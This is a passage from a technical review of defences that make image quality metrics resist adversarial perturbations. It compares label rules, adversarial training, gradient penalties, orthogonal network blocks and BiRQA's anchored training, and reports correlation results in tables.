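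Lowering the label is a more direct response. The simplest rule gives every attacked image the lowest MOS in the dataset, however faint the perturbation. A milder rule subtracts a fixed percentage, so a 5% penalty lowers a MOS of 70 to 66.5. That percentage is the same for every image and perturbation budget, and is presumably too high at 2/255 if nobody can see the noise. A third option is to set the penalty with a full-reference metric that compares the attacked image with its unattacked version, which the developer always has during training, so the penalty can differ between a smooth sky and a forest.

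In the BiRQA paper, Gushchin and colleagues raise two objections to these penalties. One is that rating scales differ between studies, so a developer has to readjust the penalty for each dataset. For example, a MOS of 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 corresponds to 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. A 5% cut turns the 3 into 2.85, which corresponds to 46.25, but turns the 50 into 47.5. The same rule lowers the same image's score by 3.75 points in one case and 2.5 in the other. A developer can fix this by converting the scales first, but conversion can't correct for differences in what viewers were asked or shown.

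Their other objection is that an attack may also fool the metric that sets the penalty. LPIPS, for example, is easy to attack. But the developer computes the training perturbations against the metric being trained, not against LPIPS, so the penalty is wrong only if the perturbations transfer to LPIPS. Zhang and colleagues found poor transfer between their four metrics, which suggests that this is often a small problem. It would be more serious if the two metrics used similar networks, and most serious if a developer used LPIPS to set the labels for training LPIPS itself.

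A more basic problem is that the penalties don't come from human ratings of attacked images. Some are guesses, fixed at 5% or 10%. Others come from full-reference metrics, which approximate human judgements of ordinary distortions such as blur and compression. Adversarial noise may bother viewers more or less than those distortions do.

In BiRQA (2026), Gushchin and colleagues leave some images in each training batch unattacked as "anchors" and require only that an attacked image still rank between the anchors with the next lower and next higher MOS. This avoids both penalties and rating scales. They assume that the perturbation is invisible or only slightly visible. That is doubtful at the 8/255 they train with, although the images in KADID-10k are already distorted and may hide some of the noise.

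The rank rule tolerates less label shift than it seems to. Each batch covers a twentieth of the dataset's MOS range and contains eight anchors. On a 100-point scale, the batch spans 5 points and the anchors are about 0.7 points apart. If noise lowers the true quality of an image by 3 points, the image should rank about four anchors lower, but training pushes its score back up. The rule therefore makes nearly the same assumption as keeping the old MOS. Its advantage is that it needs neither a penalty metric nor a common scale.

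### Which labels preserve clean accuracy?

Experiments from 2024 compared eight labelling rules for adversarially training LinearityIQA, a no-reference metric whose SROCC on KonIQ-10k was 0.931 before adversarial training. Each rule was tested in 12 training runs, covering three attacks at budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 10/255. Two of the attacks take a single step (FGSM, and FGSM from a random start), and the third takes two steps of adaptive size. The table shows the average clean SROCC of the trained metrics. MS-SSIM is a version of SSIM computed at several image sizes.

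| Label for attacked images | Mean SROCC, one-step attacks | Mean SROCC, two-step attack | Lowest of 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old MOS | 0.923 | 0.901 | 0.858 |
| Lowest MOS in the dataset | 0.919 | 0.859 | 0.843 |
| Old MOS minus 5% | 0.925 | 0.910 | 0.882 |
| Old MOS minus 10% | 0.925 | 0.914 | 0.901 |
| Penalty from PSNR | 0.915 | 0.914 | 0.906 |
| Penalty from SSIM | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.886 |
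| Penalty from MS-SSIM | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.878 |
| Penalty from LPIPS | 0.925 | 0.917 | 0.906 |

The PSNR penalty did worst with one-step attacks, and the minimum-MOS label did worst with the two-step attack. Mild penalties did slightly better than the old MOS, as we would expect if attacked images look a little worse. The mild penalties differ from each other by only a few thousandths, too little to say which is best. With one-step attacks, even their advantage over the old MOS is only about 0.002.

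The minimum-MOS and PSNR labels also made the metrics look more robust than they were. The integral robustness score measures how much less an attack raises scores after training, summed over several attack budgets. Under FGSM, it reached 8.2 with minimum-MOS labels and 7.7 with the PSNR penalty, but never exceeded 0.9 with the old MOS. Zhang and colleagues' measure, which is high when scores barely move in either direction, was at most 0.35 with minimum-MOS labels and 0.27 with the PSNR penalty, against 1.03 to 1.47 with the old MOS. The metrics had probably learned to recognise attacked images and give them very low scores, which stops an attacker from inflating a score but lets the attacker sharply lower the score of a good photograph.

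Including clean images in training matters far more than the choice of label for the attacked images. In runs with FGSM at 4/255 that started from a trained metric, SROCC was between 0.921 and 0.926 with all three labels when clean images were included. Without them, it fell to 0.848 with the old MOS, 0.841 with a fixed 5% penalty and 0.717 with the LPIPS penalty. The fixed penalty keeps the attacked images in the same order, but the LPIPS penalty can reorder them, and without clean images nothing in the training data corrects a wrong order.

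The choice between SSIM and LPIPS remains unsettled. In their 2024 benchmark, Gushchin and colleagues trained LinearityIQA and KonCept512 with each penalty and found that SSIM gave a higher SROCC under attack. In the table above, LPIPS gives a slightly higher clean SROCC. Neither result shows which penalty better matches how viewers would score the perturbed images.

### What SROCC under attack measures

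Most studies compute SROCC under attack by comparing scores for attacked images with the MOS of the originals. Gushchin and colleagues do this in their benchmark, but call the same labels inaccurate when discussing adversarial training. The error from reusing the original MOS depends on how unevenly the perturbation lowers quality across images, since an equal loss for every image leaves SROCC unchanged.

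Uneven losses put a perfect metric at a disadvantage. Suppose that MOS has a standard deviation of 15 points across the test images, and that the losses vary by s points and have no relation to the original MOS. A metric that scores every attacked image exactly as viewers would then has a PLCC with the old MOS of

15 / √(15² + s²),

which is 0.98 for s = 3 and 0.88 for s = 8. A metric that ignores the noise and repeats the old MOS gets 1. SROCC under attack therefore rewards blindness to visible noise, and a developer who selects defences by it may end up with a metric that overrates grainy photographs.

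Label shift can't explain the collapse of undefended metrics, though. A perfect metric's PLCC would fall to 0.35 only if s were about 40 points, which is implausible at these budgets. Small differences between defended metrics are less reliable. In the BiRQA paper, for example, the anchored method leads other defences by about 0.02 to 0.06 SROCC at 8/255, and uneven changes in true quality could produce a gap of that size.

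Liu and colleagues also compare a metric's scores before and after the attack. This is useful because it needs no human labels, but it measures only stability, and no change still counts as the correct response. The two comparisons can give opposite results. Under a universal perturbation, the gradient penalty slightly reduced the typical change in MANIQA's scores, from 5.8 to 5.6 points, while the typical error against the old MOS rose from 23.1 to 27.8 points.

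Ratings for a sample of attacked images would show how inaccurate the old MOS is for them. Collecting 30 ratings each for 200 attacked images and their 200 originals would take 12,000 ratings, about 1% of the number collected for KonIQ-10k. Viewers should rate both sets in the same session, without knowing which images are attacked, so that any difference in MOS comes from the perturbation and not from a change in how people use the scale.

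## What do training defences cost metrics that see only one image?

In published tests on no-reference metrics, training defences have lowered clean SROCC by between 0 and about 0.12, and by more in some runs that left clean images out of training. Metrics can often gain resistance to a one-step attack with little loss of clean SROCC, but resistance to iterated attacks is harder to get, and the defences that provided most of it also lowered clean SROCC the most. Developers have tried three approaches: training on attacked images, penalising the metric's gradient, and changing the network's structure.

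### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that keep the metric's error low even under the worst perturbation within the budget:

min_θ E [ max_{|δ_i| ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here L is the training error, y is the target score for image x, and E is the average over the training images. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers run a short attack instead. Chistyakova, Antsiferova and colleagues, in *Increasing the Robustness of Image Quality Assessment Models Through Adversarial Training* (2024), give a one-step version that repeats the following for each batch of rated images:

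1. Add random noise between −ε and ε to every pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the error with respect to the pixels, and move each value by 1.25ε in the direction that increases the error.
3. Clip the result so that no value differs from the original by more than ε.
4. Choose a target score for the attacked image, usually the old MOS or a slightly lower one.
5. Update the weights to reduce the error on the clean and attacked images together.

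Suppose a photograph has a MOS of 60 and the metric scores it 58. The attack increases the error by pushing the score down, say to 45. The weight update then moves the score of the attacked copy back towards 60. The next time the photograph appears in training, the developer computes a new perturbation against the updated weights. If the metric had scored the photograph 62, the attack would have pushed the score up, so the metric learns to resist changes in both directions.

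Training with a one-step attack nearly doubles the training time. For LinearityIQA, *Robustness as Architecture* reports 184 seconds per pass through the training set, compared with 101 for ordinary training. A ten-step attack would need about ten extra gradient computations per batch. Scoring an image takes no longer than before. The retrained metric has no separate defence for an attacker to work around, so any white-box attack on it is already adaptive.

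### Most of the loss comes from leaving out clean images

The first attempts lowered clean accuracy. Korhonen and You (2022) adversarially trained three no-reference metrics, KonCept512, PHIQNet and TRIQ. According to Chistyakova and colleagues, all three agreed less well with human scores after the training, but Korhonen and You still considered the method promising.

Chistyakova and colleagues then tested which parts of the procedure cause the loss. They trained LinearityIQA on KonIQ-10k with FGSM at 4/255, with and without clean images in each batch. Some runs started from a metric already trained on human ratings. The last two columns show the integral robustness score under a ten-step attack, where 0 means no improvement over the undefended metric.

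| Training images | Already trained on ratings? | Clean SROCC, old MOS | Clean SROCC, 5% label penalty | Robustness, old MOS | Robustness, 5% label penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended metric | – | 0.931 | – | 0 | – |
| Attacked only | No | 0.837 | 0.844 | 0.542 | 0.635 |
| Attacked only | Yes | 0.848 | 0.841 | 0.445 | 0.648 |
| Attacked and clean | No | 0.920 | 0.922 | 0.569 | 0.596 |
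| Attacked and clean | Yes | 0.921 | 0.926 | 0.585 | 0.621 |

With the old MOS as the label, adding clean images recovers 0.083 of the 0.094 lost, and robustness does not fall. Most of the loss in the attacked-only runs therefore came from leaving clean images out of adversarial training, not from making the metric robust. The remaining loss of 0.005 to 0.011 could still come from fragile cues, scarce data or wrong labels.

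Chistyakova and colleagues also blame the sharp decline on the lack of earlier training on ratings, but their figures don't support this. Earlier training adds only 0.001 to 0.004 when the batches include clean images, and it doesn't prevent the decline when they don't.

Their final recipe uses both kinds of image, a one-step attack at 2/255 from a random start, and a label penalty based on SSIM. They report that it lowered clean SROCC by no more than 1.8% for LinearityIQA, KonCept512, HyperIQA and WSP-IQA. For KonCept512, SROCC fell from 0.925 to 0.913.

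The protection was moderate. On a logarithmic measure of how far scores move, KonCept512 improved from 0.706 to 1.221 under FGSM at 2/255, but only from 0.353 to 0.587 under a ten-step attack. Chistyakova and colleagues also tried 16 attacks on LinearityIQA, most of which they had not used in training. Resistance improved against all of them except one that applies a colour filter. This counts against the claim in *Robustness as Architecture* that adversarial training protects only against the attacks used in training.

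The 1.8% figure may slightly understate the loss of accuracy on clean images, because Chistyakova and colleagues kept the version of each metric that had the best correlation on clean validation images, excluding versions from the first few passes through the data. A developer who chose the version by its robustness might lose more clean accuracy.

### Why did larger training budgets give weaker defences?

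Chistyakova and colleagues found that metrics trained on larger perturbations were less robust and lost less clean accuracy than those trained on smaller ones, the opposite of what we would expect. The table shows LinearityIQA trained with clean images and the old MOS as the label.

| Training budget | Clean SROCC, FGSM training | Clean SROCC, two-step training | Robustness to ten steps, FGSM training | Robustness to ten steps, two-step training |
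|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.920 | 0.858 | 0.714 | 0.869 |
| 4/255 | 0.922 | 0.915 | 0.586 | 0.601 |
| 8/255 | 0.922 | 0.915 | 0.468 | 0.421 |
| 10/255 | 0.924 | 0.917 | 0.386 | 0.408 |

Robustness falls steadily and by a large amount, but clean SROCC rises much less evenly. Over the whole range, it rises by only 0.004 with FGSM training and by 0.059 with two-step training, where nearly all of the gain comes between 2/255 and 4/255.

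Gushchin and colleagues report the same pattern in the 2024 version of their defence benchmark. They trained LinearityIQA and KonCept512 using a two-step attack with budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The smallest budget gave the best results overall, while the larger ones improved clean SROCC but reduced robustness. The two papers share several authors, a dataset and a training attack, so this is not really independent confirmation.

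Neither paper explains the pattern. One possible reason is that large perturbations are easy to recognise. If noise of 10 grey levels looks unlike anything in an ordinary photograph, the network can learn a separate response to attacked images and leave its scoring of clean images almost unchanged. Clean SROCC then stays high, but little of the robustness carries over to other perturbations. Noise of 2 grey levels is harder to distinguish from natural grain, so the network has to change how it scores ordinary images too.

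Training on attacks with few steps may also work poorly at large budgets, where FGSM's straight-line approximation is least accurate. A network can learn to resist one long step without becoming flatter along the way, and an attack of ten short steps will then succeed. When Chistyakova and colleagues tested the metric trained with FGSM at 10/255 against attacks of that size, it scored 1.032 on the logarithmic measure under FGSM but only 0.200 under the ten-step attack.

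Repeating the experiment with a ten-step training attack would help separate these explanations. Larger budgets should then give more robustness if the straight-line problem is the main cause, but the pattern should persist if large perturbations are too easy to recognise. Until then, the result supports using small budgets with one-step or two-step training, but it doesn't show that the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness is reversed for quality metrics in general.

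### Penalising the gradient

Gradient-norm regularisation needs no target score for attacked images. The largest score change within a small budget is about ε times the gradient's ℓ1 norm, so Liu and colleagues (2024) add the square of that norm to the training error, multiplied by a weight λ. Computing the penalty exactly would require differentiating the gradient itself, which is slow for large networks. They estimate the norm from two scores instead:

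‖∇f(x)‖₁ ≈ |f(x + h·d) − f(x)| / h, where d = sign(∇f(x)).

The step size h is 0.01 in the main experiments, or about 2.6 grey levels. If a metric scores a photograph 60 and the shifted copy 63, the estimate is 3 / 0.01 = 300.

The shifted image x + h·d is exactly what FGSM would produce with a budget of h. The penalty can therefore be written as

(λ / h²) · (f(x + h·d) − f(x))²,

which is the squared score change under FGSM, with a weight of 5 when λ = 0.0005 and h = 0.01. In practice, the method is close to one-step adversarial training in which the target for the attacked image is the metric's own score for the clean image.

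Liu and colleagues trained four metrics with and without the penalty on 80% of LIVE Challenge and tested them on the remaining 20%. Their FGSM attack raises any score of 50 or less and lowers any score above 50, so a strong attack can reverse the ranking and make SROCC negative. Neither of the two transferred attacks uses the tested metric's gradient. One applies a universal perturbation computed on another metric, and the other, from Korhonen and You, computes its perturbations on a separate network.

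| Metric | Clean SROCC | SROCC under FGSM | SROCC under universal perturbation | SROCC under Korhonen and You's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperIQA | 0.899 → 0.859 | 0.021 → 0.810 | 0.736 → 0.822 | 0.808 → 0.802 |
| DBCNN | 0.866 → 0.856 | −0.318 → 0.200 | 0.705 → 0.760 | 0.863 → 0.856 |
| LinearityIQA | 0.832 → 0.820 | −0.375 → −0.347 | 0.715 → 0.739 | 0.775 → 0.775 |
| MANIQA | 0.876 → 0.871 | 0.417 → 0.772 | 0.773 → 0.839 | 0.828 → 0.847 |

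Losing more clean accuracy does not reliably bring more protection. HyperIQA loses 0.040 and becomes highly resistant to this attack, while MANIQA gets a good part of the same benefit and loses only 0.005. LinearityIQA loses 0.012 and gains almost nothing. Against Korhonen and You's attack, the defence helps only MANIQA, so a developer who expects that kind of attack would do as well or better with the undefended versions of the other three metrics.

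SROCC also understates the loss of clean accuracy for some metrics. DBCNN's SROCC falls by only 0.010, but its PLCC falls from 0.892 to 0.849 and its typical error rises from 10.9 to 13.1 points. Shrinking all the scores towards the middle by the same factor would not change PLCC, so the penalty must have distorted DBCNN's scores in some other way too.

LinearityIQA's poor result may come from its training error, which normalises the scores within each batch. If the network halves all its raw scores, the gradient halves but the normalised scores stay the same. The network may therefore reduce the penalty partly by shrinking its raw scores, which does not improve the ranking. Liu and colleagues did not test this, but LinearityIQA was the only metric whose SROCC under attack did not improve as they raised λ from 0 to 0.003. For the other three, a larger λ raised SROCC under attack and generally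 lowered it on clean images.

The choice of h matters at least as much. Liu and colleagues varied it for DBCNN with λ fixed at 0.0005. The last column shows how much FGSM typically changes a score.

| Step size h | In grey levels | Clean SROCC | SROCC under FGSM | Typical score change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | – | 0.866 | −0.318 | 32.8 |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.788 | 0.577 | 7.4 |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 0.856 | 0.200 | 19.1 |
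| 0.1 | 25.5 | 0.846 | −0.383 | 28.8 |
| 1 | 255 | 0.844 | −0.441 | 18.8 |

The smallest step gives by far the best protection but lowers clean accuracy by 0.078. The two largest steps lower it by about 0.02 and leave the ranking under attack worse than with no defence. A step of 25 grey levels or more gives a poor estimate of the slope near the image, as Liu and colleagues point out. The weight λ/h² also falls from 500 at the smallest step to 0.0005 at the largest. A score can't keep rising at the same rate over such distances, so the squared score change doesn't grow enough to offset the smaller weight. Gradient regularisation therefore lowers DBCNN's clean accuracy by anywhere from 0.010 to 0.078, depending on the step a developer chooses.

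### Are the gradients smaller or only hidden?

A defence can make a metric's gradient small at the image itself while leaving steep slopes a short distance away. FGSM then fails because it follows a misleading gradient, but an iterated or transferred attack still works. This is a concern here because the penalty trains against an FGSM step of 0.01, and the main test also uses FGSM, with a step of 0.005. The *Supplementary Material* by Liu, Yang and colleagues gives the test step, which is only about 1.3 grey levels.

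Liu and colleagues found that gradient norms on the test images were generally smaller with the penalty for all four metrics. HyperIQA's scores also changed less with the penalty than without it when they varied the number of attack steps and the budget.

FGSM tests seem to overstate the penalty's benefit. The penalty reduced the typical score change by 23% to 59% under FGSM, but by only 4% to 26% under the transferred attacks. For HyperIQA with the penalty, both transferred attacks moved the scores further than FGSM, which is a common sign of gradient masking. However, the universal perturbation had a scale of 0.04, eight times the FGSM budget, so the comparison isn't fair.

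Liu and colleagues also show two example images per metric under a ten-step attack at 0.03, a little under 8/255. With the penalty, HyperIQA's score for one poor photograph still rises from 49 to 99, compared with 46 to 101 without it. DBCNN does better: its score for a good photograph falls from 60 to 28 with the penalty and from 71 to −10 without it. Across the eight examples, the penalty reduces the average score change from 88 to 62 points, or by 29%. For the same images under FGSM at 0.005, the reduction is 33%. If the penalty worked mainly by hiding gradients, its benefit should have shrunk much more under the ten-step attack, although eight chosen examples are weak evidence.

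A later test, in *Robustness as Architecture* (2025), supports the same conclusion. It applied the gradient penalty to three metrics trained on KonIQ-10k. On TReS, a metric that combines a convolutional network with a transformer, the penalty did not reduce the score gain under a one-step attack, but it reduced the gain under an eight-step attack by 31%. If the penalty only hid the gradients, it would have reduced the gain more under the one-step attack. The penalty probably makes metrics less sensitive, but not by enough to stop an attacker who takes several steps.

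A badly chosen attack can also make an undefended metric look robust. When Liu and colleagues had FGSM maximise the squared difference from the metric's clean score, DBCNN's SROCC fell only to 0.280, compared with −0.318 for their usual attack. With the absolute difference it was 0.899, higher than on clean images. They leave the reason open, but the cause is probably the starting point. The gradient of (f(x) − y)² is 2(f(x) − y)∇f(x), which is zero when the attack starts from the clean image, because f(x) then equals y. A one-step attack then has only rounding errors to set its direction.

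### Building stability into the network

*Robustness as Architecture* (2025) tries to limit sensitivity through the network's structure. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix, which can enlarge small differences. Ten layers that each enlarge a perturbation by a factor of 1.5 make it 58 times as large. An orthogonal matrix W preserves lengths, so the distance between W(x + δ) and Wx equals the length of δ.

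The paper adds one "RobustBlock" to an existing metric. The block pools its input into a square, halves the number of channels with an ordinary convolution, and applies a Fourier transform followed by an orthogonal convolution. The Fourier transform reduces the computation needed for the orthogonal step, because a convolution becomes a separate small matrix at each frequency. The main version makes each matrix orthogonal with the Cayley transform, (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, which is orthogonal for any real matrix A whose transpose is −A. After adding the block, the developer removes the 10% of weights that matter least (pruning) and trains the metric for five more passes through the data.

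A single block gives no guarantee for the whole metric. In the example above, making one of the ten layers orthogonal would reduce the enlargement only from 58 to 38. Even a network made entirely of length-preserving layers would give only a weak guarantee against the usual attacks. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changing every value of a 512 × 384 colour image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 24. The score could still change by up to 24, which is a useful limit only if the metric's scores span a much wider range.

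The block's position strongly affects clean accuracy. In LinearityIQA, placing it before the first convolutional block lowered SROCC from 0.926 to 0.766 and gave no protection against a one-step attack. Placing it before the last convolutional block lowered SROCC only to 0.923 and reduced the attack's score gain from 0.409 to 0.289. *Robustness as Architecture* attributes the losses to disruption of the pretrained layers, since an early block changes the input to all later layers.

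Pruning is harder to justify. Used alone, it didn't improve robustness significantly, and some metrics lost a lot of correlation even after further training. KonCept512 had a clean SROCC of 0.915 undefended, 0.920 with only the orthogonal block, and 0.884 with pruning and further training as well. The last figure is 3.4% below the undefended one, although the paper's text gives the loss for its method as less than 1%. The full method did reduce the one-step gain further, from 0.301 to 0.244.

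The block also slows down scoring, unlike the other two defences. Before pruning, LinearityIQA took 90 seconds to score the test set with the block and 32 without it.

### The three defences on the same metrics

*Robustness as Architecture* compares all three approaches on KonIQ-10k. The attack columns show how much scores rise on average, summed over budgets from 2 to 10/255, so lower is better. They combine results from KonIQ-10k and a second set of 1,000 unrated images.

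| Metric | Defence | Clean SROCC | Gain, one-step attack | Gain, eight-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearityIQA | None | 0.926 | 0.409 | 1.821 |
| | Gradient penalty | 0.904 | 0.305 | 1.479 |
| | Adversarial training | 0.855 | 0.365 | 1.373 |
| | Architecture | 0.921 | 0.261 | 1.481 |
| KonCept512 | None | 0.915 | 0.359 | 1.190 |
| | Gradient penalty | 0.794 | 0.122 | 0.250 |
| | Adversarial training | 0.815 | 0.062 | 0.078 |
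| | Architecture | 0.884 | 0.244 | 0.534 |
| TReS | None | 0.918 | 0.300 | 1.086 |
| | Gradient penalty | 0.887 | 0.307 | 0.748 |
| | Adversarial training | 0.886 | 0.357 | 1.085 |
| | Architecture | 0.919 | 0.314 | 1.084 |

The architectural defence has the best clean SROCC in every group, but it does not always improve robustness. On TReS it leaves clean SROCC unchanged and gives no protection against either attack. On LinearityIQA it has the lowest gain under the one-step attack, but under the eight-step attack it and the gradient penalty both reduce the gain by only 19%. It is still the better of the two there, because it lowers clean SROCC by 0.005 rather than 0.022.

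KonCept512 is the only metric here that becomes hard to attack in eight steps, but it loses a lot of clean accuracy. Adversarial training removes 93% of the attack's gain and lowers clean SROCC by 0.100. The gradient penalty removes 79% and lowers SROCC by 0.121, while the architectural defence removes 55% and lowers it by 0.031.

The adversarial training in this comparison was probably not the best available. It left KonCept512 at 0.815 and LinearityIQA at 0.855, whereas Chistyakova and colleagues had reported 0.913 and 0.922 for their final recipe a year earlier. Differences in image size and training details may explain part of the gap, but 0.855 is closer to their results without clean images. A well-tuned version might therefore match the architectural defence on clean accuracy. We can't tell whether it would keep the 93% reduction, because the two papers measure robustness differently.

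LinearityIQA's one-step result for adversarial training is also uncertain. The table above gives a gain of 0.365, a second table in the paper gives −0.209, and a poster of *Robustness as Architecture* gives 0.209. The poster leaves out the eight-step results but includes two other attacks, a universal perturbation and one that shifts parts of the image slightly. Under both attacks, LinearityIQA's scores rise less with the gradient penalty or adversarial training than with the architectural defence.

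### Transformers and vision-language metrics

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. In 2024, Gushchin and colleagues adversarially trained only LinearityIQA and KonCept512 because the training takes so much computation. Results for the transformer-based metrics MANIQA and TReS were mixed. The gradient penalty lowered MANIQA's clean accuracy by 0.005 on LIVE Challenge and TReS's by 0.031 on KonIQ-10k.

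Metrics built on vision-language models may behave differently. The 2025 version of the benchmark by Gushchin and colleagues includes one, CLIP-IQA+. These metrics use CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and score a picture by how well it fits descriptions such as "good photo" and "bad photo". In the MSU robustness benchmark, the scores of the undefended CLIP-IQA moved less under I-FGSM than those of KonCept512, so it may need less correction. But CLIP learned from far more images than any rated dataset contains, and adversarial training on a few thousand photographs could damage what it learned. The damage from placing the RobustBlock early in LinearityIQA shows how sensitive pretrained layers can be.

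Gushchin and colleagues introduced anchored training with BiRQA in February 2026 for metrics that compare an image with its original. Researchers could also try it on no-reference metrics, because its ranking rule needs only clean images with known MOS.

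## What do training defences cost metrics that compare an image with its original?

Metrics that compare an image with its original can also lose clean accuracy when they are adversarially trained. In the BiRQA paper, three kinds of adversarial training lowered the clean SROCC of three full-reference metrics by 0.013 to 0.059, which is well within the range for no-reference metrics. But when general-purpose vision networks such as CLIP are used to compare images, they agree with people better after adversarial training. The two findings are probably compatible, because only the metrics in the BiRQA paper had already learned from human judgements.

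### LPIPS and R-LPIPS

LPIPS passes both images through AlexNet, an older network that recognises objects, and compares the network's internal responses. Its distance between images x and x₀ is

d(x, x₀) = Σ_j mean ‖w_j ⊙ (o_j(x) − o_j(x₀))‖²,

where o_j is the response of layer j, w_j holds one learned weight per channel of that layer, ⊙ multiplies channel by channel, and the mean is over positions in the image. During training, a second small network turns the distances of two distorted images from their original into a predicted share of viewers who prefer each. The developer adjusts the weights until the predictions match the votes in BAPPS.

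In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) added the usual min-max procedure to LPIPS training, perturbing one of the two distorted images. AlexNet stays fixed, so training can only reduce the weights of the channels that the attack changes most, and can't make any channel more stable.

The table shows two-alternative accuracy (2AFC) on BAPPS, in percent. The attack is PGD at 8/255 on one of the distorted images, and the last row is the unweighted average of the six rows above it.

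| Type of distortion | LPIPS, clean | R-LPIPS, clean | LPIPS, attacked | R-LPIPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 74.6 | 70.9 | 64.2 | 66.3 |
| From neural networks | 83.5 | 83.0 | 70.0 | 75.2 |
| Super-resolution | 71.4 | 71.8 | 58.9 | 63.3 |
| Deblurring | 60.9 | 60.8 | 53.7 | 54.9 |
| Colourisation | 65.5 | 65.6 | 58.7 | 58.0 |
| Frame interpolation | 63.0 | 63.3 | 54.0 | 56.6 |
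| Average | 69.8 | 69.2 | 59.9 | 62.4 |

Nearly all of the loss in clean accuracy is on traditional distortions, such as noise, blur and compression, as the fragile-cue explanation predicts. Ghazanfari and colleagues also trained a version on perturbations of limited Euclidean length. It lost only 1.4 points on traditional distortions and almost nothing on average, but it gained 1.4 points instead of 2.4 under the attack in the table.

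The attack was weak, though. It left LPIPS at 60%, whereas reversing every choice LPIPS made would have lowered its score to about 30%. Later tests were much harsher. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, attacked the original image with 100 steps at 4/255, half the earlier budget, and R-LPIPS fell from 72.8% to 7.0%. They count each choice as either right or wrong, so a successful attack can bring the score to 0.

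Ghazanfari and colleagues also compared images with perturbed copies. Changes of up to 0.05 per pixel value, or about 13 grey levels, pushed the LPIPS distance above 0.5 for nearly all the photographs, while the R-LPIPS distance stayed much smaller. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because halving all the weights of LPIPS would cut every distance to a quarter without changing which of two images is rated closer to an original.

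### Anchored adversarial training

Gushchin and colleagues presented BiRQA at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The metric computes four simple maps from the two images, at each of four image sizes, to describe structural similarity, local detail, colour difference and fine texture. A small network passes information between the sizes in both directions, then outputs a score. BiRQA is fast, processing about 15 full-HD frames per second, and is very accurate even without a defence.

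The defence is a separate training stage that also works for other metrics. The eight clean anchors in each batch include the images with the lowest and highest MOS, and the developer attacks the other eight images with ten steps of PGD at 8/255. Let s be the metric's score for an attacked image, and let s₋ and s₊ be its scores for the anchors with the next lower and next higher MOS. The ranking loss for that image is

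ℓ = max(0, s − s₊, s₋ − s) / R,

where R is the batch's MOS range, one twentieth of the dataset's.

On a 100-point scale, R is 5. For example, an attacked image might have an old MOS of 60.4. Its nearest anchors have MOS values of 60.0 and 60.7, and the metric scores them 60.1 and 60.9. If the attack raises the image's score to 63.4, that is 2.5 points above the upper anchor's score, so the loss is 2.5 / 5 = 0.5. Any score between 60.1 and 60.9 gives a loss of zero.

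The full training loss adds half the ordinary error against MOS to half the average of the four largest ranking losses in the batch. The ordinary part keeps the anchors' scores accurate, and the ranking part moves the attacked images' scores back between them.

### What the error bound covers

Gushchin and colleagues prove a limit on the largest error E in a batch:

E ≤ ε + η + Rδ.

In this formula, ε is the largest error on any anchor, not the attack budget. η is the largest gap in MOS between an attacked image and either of its two nearest anchors, and δ is the largest ranking loss. In the proof, an attacked image scores at most Rδ above its upper anchor. That anchor's score is at most ε above its own MOS, which is at most η above the attacked image's MOS. The same argument with the lower anchor limits how far the score can fall below the image's MOS.

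Their example uses MOS values from 0 to 10. With R = 10, anchors accurate to 0.1, gaps of at most 0.25 and a ranking loss of at most 0.01, the limit is

E ≤ 0.1 + 0.25 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.45.

The numbers in this example differ from those in actual training. Gaps of 0.25 across the whole scale would take about 41 anchors, but a batch has eight. In a real batch on this scale, R is 0.5 and neighbouring anchors are about 0.07 apart, so the same anchor error and ranking loss give a limit of about 0.18. The training loss also averages the four largest ranking losses, while the theorem's limit depends on the largest one. If the average is 0.01, one loss could be as high as 0.04, which would raise the limit in the example from 0.45 to 0.75.

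More importantly, δ depends on the perturbations that PGD found for the images in that batch. If a stronger attack pushes the same image further past its anchor, both δ and the limit grow. The theorem also gives no value of δ for new images, so anchored training is not a certified defence. The errors in the theorem are relative to the old MOS, so a small E is weak evidence of accuracy where the noise has visibly lowered the image's quality.

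Gushchin and colleagues report that the largest error during training on KADID-10k never exceeded the limit. This is expected if they measured ε, η and δ on the same batch as the error, because the inequality then holds by arithmetic.

Results on test images confirm that the limit doesn't hold for them. If MOS has a standard deviation of 2 on the 10-point scale and no score is wrong by more than 0.45, PLCC cannot fall below √(1 − (0.45/2)²) ≈ 0.97. Under AutoAttack, the anchored BiRQA has an SROCC of 0.597. PLCC and SROCC measure slightly different things, but many errors must be far larger than 0.45.

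### Results on KADID-10k

Gushchin and colleagues compared anchoring with two other kinds of adversarial training on three metrics. "Plain" training reuses the original mean opinion score (MOS), while "adjusted labels", the approach of Chistyakova and colleagues, changes the target score for attacked images. All the defences trained on ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, and all the test attacks have the same budget. FACPA, an attack designed for quality metrics, uses a trained network to generate the perturbation.

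| Metric | Training | Clean SROCC | FGSM | AutoAttack | FACPA | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | Undefended | 0.893 | 0.542 | 0.239 | 0.496 | 46 |
| | Plain | 0.858 | 0.570 | 0.266 | 0.515 | 123 |
| | Adjusted labels | 0.852 | 0.730 | 0.481 | 0.753 | 101 |
| | Anchored | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.532 | 0.796 | 339 |
| TOPIQ | Undefended | 0.938 | 0.524 | 0.269 | 0.512 | 352 |
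| | Plain | 0.879 | 0.533 | 0.314 | 0.509 | 437 |
| | Adjusted labels | 0.892 | 0.839 | 0.552 | 0.760 | 514 |
| | Anchored | 0.911 | 0.847 | 0.576 | 0.798 | 542 |
| BiRQA | Undefended | 0.954 | 0.568 | 0.350 | 0.503 | 105 |
| | Plain | 0.902 | 0.571 | 0.357 | 0.502 | 218 |
| | Adjusted labels | 0.907 | 0.801 | 0.560 | 0.788 | 205 |
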